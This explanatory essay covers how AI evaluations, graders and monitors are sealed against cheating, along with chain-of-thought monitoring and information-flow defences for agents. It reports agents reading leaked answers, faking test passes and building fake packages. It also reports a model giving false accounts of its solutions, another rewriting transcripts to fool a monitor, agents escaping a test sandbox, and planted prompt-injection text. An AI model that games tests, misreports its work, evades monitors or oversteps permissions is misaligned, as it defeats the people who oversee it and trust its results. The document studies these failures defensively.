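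Repairing a benchmark does not update the copies people have already made. SWE-bench's maintainers had removed the future history from their test environments, but Cursor was still using older ones. Answers can also remain on the disk outside the history. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that one model, GLM-5.2, opened local answer files on 103 tasks, and on none after the test's designers added controls.

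Some leaks reveal only that an answer exists. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a small program called jq. The test environment contained a newer version of jq in which the bug no longer occurred, so the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. Nothing in a properly sealed environment, including the versions of ordinary tools, should depend on whether the fix exists.

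Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested searched for the answer even in a sealed environment where there was nothing to find, though the seal held. A notice asking agents not to look is a weak substitute for sealing the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places reference solutions in a folder marked off limits. In a run whose prompt gave no instruction about this, the model Kimi K3 found a solution, wrote "JACKPOT!" in its reasoning and planned to run it to get the correct output.

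### Instructions that give away the solution

Like a clean-room specification, a benchmark's task description should state what is required without revealing the solution. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose main defect was that the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. One task's instructions identified which block of code to change inside a particular function. The repaired version described only which error the application should report.

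The opposite defect was much more common. In 141 tasks, the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned, such as an exact name or value, so a correct solution could fail.

The benchmark's developers repaired the instructions using a process very close to a clean room. One engineer, who could see the original fix, edited the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, wrote a solution from the edited instructions alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing shows that the instructions contain enough information, but someone who knows the solution still has to judge whether they give too much away. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours, and they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

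### Protecting the grader

A grader has to run the agent's code against hidden tests. If it does this in the environment where the agent has been working, the agent may be able to read the tests or change the tools that run them. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with a script that replaced the Python program with one that always printed "PASSED". The script got full marks without changing any source code.

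The developers now save the agent's work as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. This caught several cases in which agents that could not download a software package made a fake one in the environment. Their solutions passed there but failed in the fresh copy. A fake package inside the patch would still get through, so the developers also check the patches.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) protects its grader from the code it runs. The grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. It also shuts down anything the agent left running. When a task requires an upgrade, the grader gets the version number from the running program, because an agent could edit the number in a settings file without doing the upgrade.

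### Soft contamination

The barriers described so far keep an agent from finding the answer during the test. Answers can also reach a model through its training data, where the usual barrier is a filter that removes text matching the test questions. This filter misses reworded questions, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. A model that learns to solve a semantic duplicate has also learned to solve the test question. For example, the test may ask for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data may contain a differently written function that does the same job.

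Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They covered all of the later training data and a 1% sample of the much larger general collection. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data by standard methods. When the researchers tried the published filters on these duplicates, the best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

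To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers used MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with no duplicates in the Olmo data they had searched. They split it in half and wrote four reworded versions of each puzzle in one half. They put these 500 versions into a training set of 10,000 examples, so that each puzzle had about as many duplicates as they had estimated for a typical MBPP problem. On the other half of the puzzles, which had no duplicates in the training set, three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data.

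Contamination is hard to remove question by question, because deleting every duplicate of one puzzle would not undo what the model learned from duplicates of the others. Spiesberger and colleagues call the resulting gain "shallow generalization" because it mostly did not extend to similar benchmarks. The evidence for that limit is weaker, since Olmo scored close to chance on the comparison test for MuSR and might have failed to improve for other reasons. In a separate experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP problems did raise the score on another coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%. The effect also varied by task, and reworded ZebraLogic logic puzzles did not help at all.

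Using new tasks only partly prevents contamination. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a system that continuously collects recent software tasks from GitHub, so that a model can be tested on bugs newer than its training data. But a new bug may closely resemble hundreds of old ones. Whether solving it counts as contamination depends on how the score will be used. A company choosing a coding agent may not care whether the agent can fix bugs in general or only common kinds, but a researcher measuring general reasoning does.

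### StrongDM's held-out scenarios

The same separation is useful in ordinary software development, where an agent's code is accepted if it passes the tests. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (Willison, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company, that works under the rule that no human writes or reviews the code. If agents write both the program and its tests, they can produce tests that always pass. The team therefore writes "scenarios", each describing something a user would do from start to finish, and stores them where the coding agents can't see them. StrongDM compares them to a holdout set, which is data kept out of a model's training to test it later.

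A language model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build imitations of services such as Slack and Jira from their public documentation. This avoids the real services' usage limits, but an error in an imitation could let a faulty program pass.

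In a benchmark, the model usually gets one attempt and never learns its score. A development team wants its agents to fix what failed, so it has to give them some information about the scenarios. If the agents receive a separate pass or fail for each of 100 scenarios, every round can reveal up to 100 bits, and a written explanation reveals more. After enough rounds, the agents may produce a program that handles those scenarios and little else. A team could limit this by returning only the overall score during development and keeping a second set of scenarios for the final decision. With only the overall score, agents would take longer to find each fault.

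### A procedure for sealing an evaluation

The order matters, because the early steps decide what the later ones have to block.

1. Decide what the score should measure and which tools the agent may use. Jain points out that searching the web or a project's history is sometimes part of the skill under test. This step costs no realism, but scores obtained under different rules are not comparable, so the evaluator should publish the rules with the score.

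2. Choose private tasks, or tasks newer than the model's training data. Outsiders can't repeat a test on private tasks. A set that changes every month stays fresh, but a higher score may then mean easier tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, to show whether a gain extends beyond the first.

3. Have someone who has not seen the solution solve each task from the instructions. This makes the test fairer and more repeatable, at a considerable cost in labour. It also makes it less realistic, since real bug reports are often vague and part of a programmer's job is to find out what the user meant.

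4. Build an environment that contains nothing from after the task's starting date. Keeping the earlier history costs little realism, while deleting all of it deprives the agent of a normal source of information. The evaluator should save a copy of the finished environment, because the old package versions it needs may disappear from the internet.

5. Block all network traffic except the connection to the model, and turn off any search tool that runs outside the sandbox. This probably costs the most realism, since programmers look things up constantly, and an unusually bare environment may also tell the model that it is being tested. It helps reproducibility because the web changes from week to week. A test of web search can use a saved collection of pages, which is repeatable but much smaller than the real web. The alternative is a list of blocked sites, which needs regular additions, so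 two runs a few months apart are not quite the same test. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation.

6. Grade the work in a fresh environment that the agent has never touched. The result is easier to reproduce because it depends only on the submitted files. But an agent that solved the problem partly by installing a program or changing a system setting will fail, even if its solution would be acceptable in practice.

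7. Read every transcript with an AI tool, and have people check the cases it flags. Close any leak that turns up, re-run the affected tasks, and publish the old and new scores with the number of cases. This costs no realism. It does mean that a score can change months later, as Opus 4.6's did, so anyone quoting it should give the version.

8. Retire tasks whose answers have entered the training data. Replacing the tasks breaks the comparison with older scores, unless the evaluator also runs some of the older models on the new set.

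## Choosing what a monitor or grader may see

When an AI tool searches transcripts for cheating, the agent under suspicion has written much of what the tool reads. The agent's explanation may lead the tool to classify a bad action as acceptable. A web page or file quoted in the transcript may also contain instructions that an attacker planted. Designers therefore sometimes withhold material from a monitor or grader to protect its judgement, even though none of the material is secret.

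A model's explanations can mislead human reviewers too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), who tests models for cheating, describes attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the account was false. Its numbers differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. This is one tester's experience from a couple of days' work, but a reviewer who saw only the code could not have made the same mistake.

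The usual remedy is blind judging, which hides information that could sway the judge's verdict but is irrelevant to the question. When Cursor used an agent to look for retrieved fixes, for example, it did not tell the agent which attempts had passed. A grader comparing two answers should not see which model wrote each one. What to hide depends on the question, though, since a grader judging whether an explanation is clear must read it.

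Noninterference makes the goal precise. Rewriting the agent's explanation without changing its actions should not change the verdict.

### What auto mode's classifier sees

Claude Code normally asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a monitor that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier makes most of these decisions instead. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026.

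The harness lets the agent read files, search, and edit code inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, new subagents, and changes outside the project. Before a check, the harness removes the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and everything the tools returned, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and the commands themselves.

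The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. If this check returns a block, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

Removing the agent's messages prevents the agent from arguing for its own actions, for instance by telling the classifier that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier. Removing tool results keeps planted text away from the classifier. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send a project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never reads the file, but it sees an upload of passwords that the user did not ask for, which is reason enough to block the upload.

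Planted text can still reach the agent and change what it does. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. This program reads hostile text but cannot approve actions. If it misses an attack, the classifier still judges the resulting command without having read the text that prompted it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. The reason reveals something about the classifier's rules, as a gatekeeper's explained rejections do, so retries need a limit. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

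A test of a different monitor, which watches training runs, suggests how much feedback can matter. In its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test in which the model rewrote transcripts of known cheating to make the monitor less likely to notice. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every kind of cheating as severe. When the model had up to 50 edits and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the kinds were rated below severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it keeps this monitor out of training, much as a development team withholds tests from its coding agents. The result is still a good reason to keep a monitor's reasoning from the agent it watches.

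### Three versions of the transcript

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier more than this, and less.

| What the classifier sees | Result |
| --- | --- |
| User messages, tool calls, the agent's messages and tool results | Worse at catching overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest dangerous actions missed, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |

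The tool-calls-only version failed because it left out the user's messages. Whether deleting a branch of the code is acceptable depends mostly on whether the user asked for it, and only those messages show that.

More surprisingly, the full transcript made the classifier worse. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, and the difference matters because a better model might cope with the extra length but still be influenced by the framing. Replacing the agent's messages with neutral text of the same length would help show which matters more.

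### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Employees had refused the overeager actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless real actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
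| Synthetic leaks let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable, since few people would accept a tool that wrongly blocked one action in twelve. But it also makes auto mode considerably less safe, raising the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because the second stage checks only actions that the first has flagged, the whole increase consists of dangerous actions that the classifier flagged and then let through after reasoning about them. These make up about three-fifths of the overeager actions it missed.

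The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had few examples because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice.

### Consent and missing context

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

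Hiding more text would not help here, because the misleading evidence is in the user's own messages. Anthropic has since stopped relying on the classifier to judge consent for some actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

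Withholding tool results from the classifier causes a different problem. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the classifier from planted text. A harness could recover some of the lost information by giving the classifier a single bit that indicates whether the name had appeared in an earlier tool result, which would leave an attacker almost no room to insert a persuasive argument.

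Anthropic later made some additions of this kind. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. Its input now includes whether a code repository is public or private, and whether a command is about to discard unsaved work. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The March version had therefore left out some information that the classifier needed.

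### The comparison with human approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. Its main evidence was a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked them 937 times (89%).

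The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these are probably for harmless commands, but a person who approves nearly everything can easily stop reading the prompts.

The testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a real customer database. The study compares the classifier with people who have got used to clicking "approve". Anthropic concedes in its March account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

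Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose when to turn on auto mode and may use it for different kinds of work.

The results on planted text are even weaker evidence of how well the classifier works. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to stop.

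### A second monitor that reads the reasoning

Models usually write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can reveal an intention that the actions alone don't show. For instance, deleting a log file may be routine tidying, but if the agent has written that it wants to hide a mistake, a monitor that reads the chain of thought can detect that intention. Auto mode's classifier can't, because it doesn't see the reasoning.

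Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary, since the classifier can stop a harmful action even when the agent's reasoning looks innocent. To get both benefits, a developer should keep the monitors separate. The one that reads the reasoning may block an action or raise an alarm, but it should not be able to approve anything the classifier has blocked. If misleading reasoning then keeps that monitor from objecting, the developer is still as safe as with the classifier alone. With a single monitor that read everything, misleading reasoning could prevent a correct block. Using two monitors does produce more false alarms.

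A monitor that reads reasoning also has limits. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons.

Anthropic makes the narrower claim that Mythos Preview generally has to write down its reasoning when a problem takes many steps, because it can do only a limited amount of work in producing each piece of text. As a check, the company replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so at least in mathematics it was not relying on anything hidden in the exact wording.

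A model can have a thought that takes few steps without writing it in its reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos's internal activity during behavioural tests. In about 29% of the transcripts, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning. A second monitor reading only that reasoning would have missed these suspicions.

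Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful over time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended it as one safety method among several but warned that it may be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. By September, some safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

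OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. The study measured how well models perform without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Better initial training and some design changes improved performance without written reasoning. Later training, including training on text from other models, could increase control over how the reasoning looks. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but both suggest that monitoring will get harder. A second monitor is worth having now, but developers should not relax the classifier's rules because of it.

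### Why a fresh context is not an independent judge

A harness can give a reviewer a fresh context without the writer's explanations. But if the reviewer is the same model as the writer, it has the same weights, and whatever led the model to write something badly may also lead it to approve the result.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment from the previous round in which GPT-6 Astra misread its own results. Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A fresh session of Astra could review that report with all the relevant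 facts and still misread them in the same way.

A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability does not reduce a model's preference for its own work and can increase it. Hiding which model wrote an answer probably won't remove this preference. A model can favour its own answer without recognising it, because the same training shaped both how it writes and what it rates highly.

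Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. Even a person and a model miss some of the same faults. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16.

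The same concern applies to auto mode, where one Claude model judges the actions of another. Removing the agent's prose keeps it from persuading the judge, but can't remove a blind spot that both models acquired in training. A reviewer model from another company should share fewer blind spots, although all large models learn from much of the same public text. Ordinary tests also help, because style doesn't affect whether code passes. To measure a model's bias toward its own answers, a developer can collect pairs of answers, one from a person and one from the model, where people agree that the person's is better, and count how often the model picks its own.

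### Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if training has not taught the model to make that reasoning look good. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader or ordinary program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader can read the reasoning and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it is cheating. The model can then raise its score either by cheating less or by cheating just as often without writing about it, and the reward alone doesn't show which happened.

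Developers try to hide a model's reasoning from whatever calculates the reward, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring later. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) described this as its continuing practice.

The practice failed in later models. Anthropic reported that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning attempts. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. It also disclosed that filters with access to reasoning had screened some training data taken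 from earlier models.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two other breaches. An earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, graders could see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood notes that Anthropic had put less effort into protecting its models' reasoning because its case for their safety does not depend much on reading it.

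Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a random sample of attempts and checking whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. This is a noninterference test for the grader, and a computer can run it on a very large sample. Reading the grader's exact input for 100 random attempts would have had an over 99.9% chance of exposing the larger error, which occurred at a rate of 8%, but an under 1% chance of exposing the smaller one. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching such errors before training would take one person a couple of weeks to build.

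### OpenAI's breach

OpenAI found a similar problem when it ran a new automated detection system on past training. During part of several models' training, graders had been able to read the models' reasoning. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research assesses OpenAI's account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

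OpenAI concluded that this probably did little harm. The graders gave about the same scores with and without the reasoning, and a measure of how easily a monitor could read the models stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

Redwood mostly agrees but points out that reinforcement learning at this scale could turn a very small bias into a real change. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while both of OpenAI's measurements looked normal. Redwood's reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed signs of this kind. OpenAI's staff consider the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

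Even a perfect barrier between reasoning and reward would leave indirect ways for training to affect a model's reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer can still change how the model writes its reasoning, and training a new model on an older model's output may pass on the older model's habits. Redwood thinks either effect could matter more than OpenAI's accident.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest restoring monitorability with a further stage of training. This stage rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output and uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward depends on the reasoning, so the information barrier has to let the code that calculates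 it read the reasoning, while hiding the reasoning from every other grader.

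## Letting agents use credentials and private data

An agent may need credentials and private data to do its task. A credential, such as a password or an access token, only has to accompany a request, so the model never needs to read it. But the model often has to read private data, such as an email it is answering. A developer can therefore keep credentials away from the agent entirely, but has to control where private data goes after the agent reads it.

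### A request through a vault and proxy

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company redesigned a service that runs agents for its customers. In the first version, the harness, the agent's files and the credentials shared one container. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to plant instructions in a web page that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

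In the new version, the harness runs outside the sandbox, and code in the sandbox can't reach the credentials used for tasks such as filing a user's bug report in a company's issue tracker.

1. Before the session, the user authorises access to the tracker, and the service stores the resulting token in a vault, a protected store outside the sandbox.
2. The model writes a tool request containing the title and text of the bug report.
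3. The request goes to a proxy, a program that makes calls on the agent's behalf, together with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find the tracker's token in the vault, then calls the tracker.
5. The tracker's reply comes back to the model as the result of its request.

The tracker's token never enters the context, the sandbox, or the harness. The session token still needs protection, since anyone who had it could presumably ask the proxy to make the same calls.

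Code repositories work differently because git runs inside the sandbox. While setting up the sandbox, the service uses the repository's access token to download the code, then builds the token into git's connection to the repository. The agent can then push and pull changes without handling the token. Anthropic says this design also keeps the token out of reach, but doesn't explain how. One common method writes the token to a settings file in the project folder, where any program in the sandbox could read it. Developers who copy the design should search the finished sandbox for the token.

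### Adding the credential at the network boundary

A firewall can replace the proxy for ordinary web requests. Anthropic's announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes two such services. Vercel's firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox, so the credentials never enter it. Cloudflare also adds secrets to outgoing requests, and lets customers inspect, redirect or change those requests.

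This approach suits agents that write their own code, because a script can call a service without a special tool. But any other code in the sandbox can call the service too, including a malicious package the agent has installed. A tool proxy is more restrictive because it accepts only the calls that its tools define.

The firewall should add each credential only to requests to the service that issued it. It should also block any debugging page that repeats the whole request in its reply, because the reply would carry the credential into the sandbox.

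### Why narrow permissions are not enough

Companies often limit the damage from a stolen token by narrowing its scope, the list of things it permits. Anthropic doesn't want to depend on this, because it works only if there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. For example, a token that only allows edits to one project may be enough to change the project's build script, which another machine then runs with much wider access, though a weak model might never find that route.

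Anthropic had already seen a similar assumption go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, which made the resets useless. Those resets only wasted effort, but an attacker can exploit an outdated assumption about a token to get in.

Narrow scopes are still worth having, because an agent that cannot read a key can still misuse the access it gives. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. To do this, it needed permission to change the repository but didn't need to read a key. A rule against deleting shared branches would have stopped the command, while a vault or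 a firewall would have let it through.

Hiding credentials from agents would have helped in the cases where agents uploaded a GitHub token and searched for spare ones, because an agent can't upload or find a token that isn't in its environment.

However, Claude Code often runs on an engineer's own computer, which also holds the engineer's keys. In auto mode, the classifier protects them with a rule against scanning credential stores for usable tokens. The classifier misses some overeager actions, so removing the keys is more reliable where possible.

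### Labels on private data

A vault doesn't protect the tracker's replies, which enter the context because the model has to work with them. Software can control where such data goes next by labeling it and checking the labels before each tool call, a method called information-flow control. The confidentiality part of a label lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether the source is trusted, which matters because untrusted text may contain planted instructions.

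When an agent combines data from two sources, the software combines their labels. If the first source has the set of readers R₁ and the second has R₂, then

readers(result) = R₁ ∩ R₂

so only people who could read both sources may read the result. The result is trusted only if both sources are. Before the agent sends anything, the software checks that every recipient is among the readers. Before a consequential action such as a payment, it checks that nothing untrusted influenced the request.

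Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that handles Alex's unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. Each email has a label listing who may read it. Priya's is {Alex, Priya} and Marco's is {Alex, Marco}, so anything the agent writes after reading both is labeled {Alex}, the only person on both lists. The software will not let the agent reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the reply's label would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent it without approval.

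The rule is this cautious because the software can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's output, so it treats all of them as if they did. The rule would also stop the agent from thanking Priya for the figures, since the message might contain something from Marco's email. In either case, the software can ask Alex for permission and show exactly who would gain access to what, which is more useful than a general request.

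Much of the later work builds on two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it. As Girrens and Wang explain, each tool then has its own rules about those labels. For example, a tool might accept an address only from a trusted source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, adds that CaMeL separates the agent's choice of steps from the outside data it handles, so text planted in that data has less influence over what the agent does next.

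### Data an agent can pass on unread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that treats some private data rather like a credential. The harness checks the label on everything a tool returns. If the label is more restrictive than the context's, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later request, and the harness fills in the contents when it makes the call. The context's label doesn't change, so the agent can keep using its other tools.

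How much the main model has to see depends on the task.

| Task | What the main model sees |
| --- | --- |
| Forward the latest three emails to a colleague | The name of a variable |
| Summarise the emails and send the summary | The names of two variables; a second model reads the emails and writes the summary |
| Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | A yes-or-no answer from the second model, and the names of variables |

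The second model has no tools, so instructions planted in an email can't make it act, but they can still make it write a false or empty summary. In the calendar task, a single bit derived from the emails reaches the main model. A policy can accept this because one bit is too little to carry instructions. Costa and colleagues left such restricted answers out of the version they tested because most of their test tasks didn't need them.

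They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with instructions planted in the data. Against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES's hidden variables but no label checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks none did. (The benchmark's own scoring counted three, which Costa and colleagues examined and rejected.)

This protection reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and FIDES with its checks completed 50%. Some of this loss was intended. For instance, many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks forbid. Adding checks to the ordinary agent without hidden variables cut its score to 42%. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8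 points to 16 with o1, a stronger model that made better use of the variables.

The same benchmark would be of little use for testing a defence today. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, followed none of the benchmark's planted instructions in 160 attempts on the office tasks.

FIDES doesn't achieve noninterference, because an observer can still learn about secret data from what the agent chooses to do. If the agent adds a meeting to a shared calendar only when an email asks for one, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the email. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, since it would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after using a tool that could read secrets.

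### An email-and-notes task, step by step

Labels alone also block harmless messages, because they don't reflect what a message says. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that adds a gatekeeper that reads the message. In one of the paper's examples, Jane is a health professional whose agent can read her email, including details about her client Mark. Mark's ex-wife, Emily, invites Jane to contribute to a shared page in the note-taking service Notion.

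1. Before the agent starts, FlowSeal has a register of three records that belong to Mark: a diagnosis of depression, a diagnosis of an anxiety disorder, and a note that the depression has recently got worse.
2. The agent takes Emily's invitation for routine work and doesn't ask whether it may share the records.
3. It drafts an entry containing clinical details and calls the tool that edits the page. An interceptor, which is ordinary software between the agent and its tools, holds the call.
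4. The interceptor looks up the recipient. Emily is on neither the list of approved people nor the list of blocked ones, so the text needs checking.
5. A separate model receives the three records and the draft, but not the conversation. It can answer only "safe" or "blocked", and it blocks the draft.
6. The agent rewrites the entry to say that Jane is supporting the client "through standard wellness protocols". The checker accepts this version, and the interceptor lets the call through.

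The agent's misjudgement in step 2 did no harm because the interceptor examines every outgoing call, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Emily can't persuade the checker, because it never receives what Emily wrote. Auto mode's classifier ignores the agent's own messages for much the same reason.

Emily may still have learned from the final entry the private fact that Mark was receiving support. The checker compares a draft only with the three registered records, which didn't include that fact.

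### What FlowSeal prevents and what it costs

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal with eight kinds of attack, in which an outsider tries to get private data through ordinary requests. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. The three attacks they designed themselves obtained 0.5% to 2.3% of the items from FlowSeal, compared with 43.8% to 75.6% from an agent whose only defence was detailed written instructions about identity and consent.

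On harmless tasks, none of which required sharing private data, the agent with FlowSeal succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defences. But in a separate test, where the data's owner was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, the agent with FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the four other defences in that test. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. Sharing so little would be a serious failing in an assistant meant to send someone's medical records to a new doctor.

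Shim and colleagues also removed parts of FlowSeal and measured the effect on one of their attacks and on the harmless tasks.

| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
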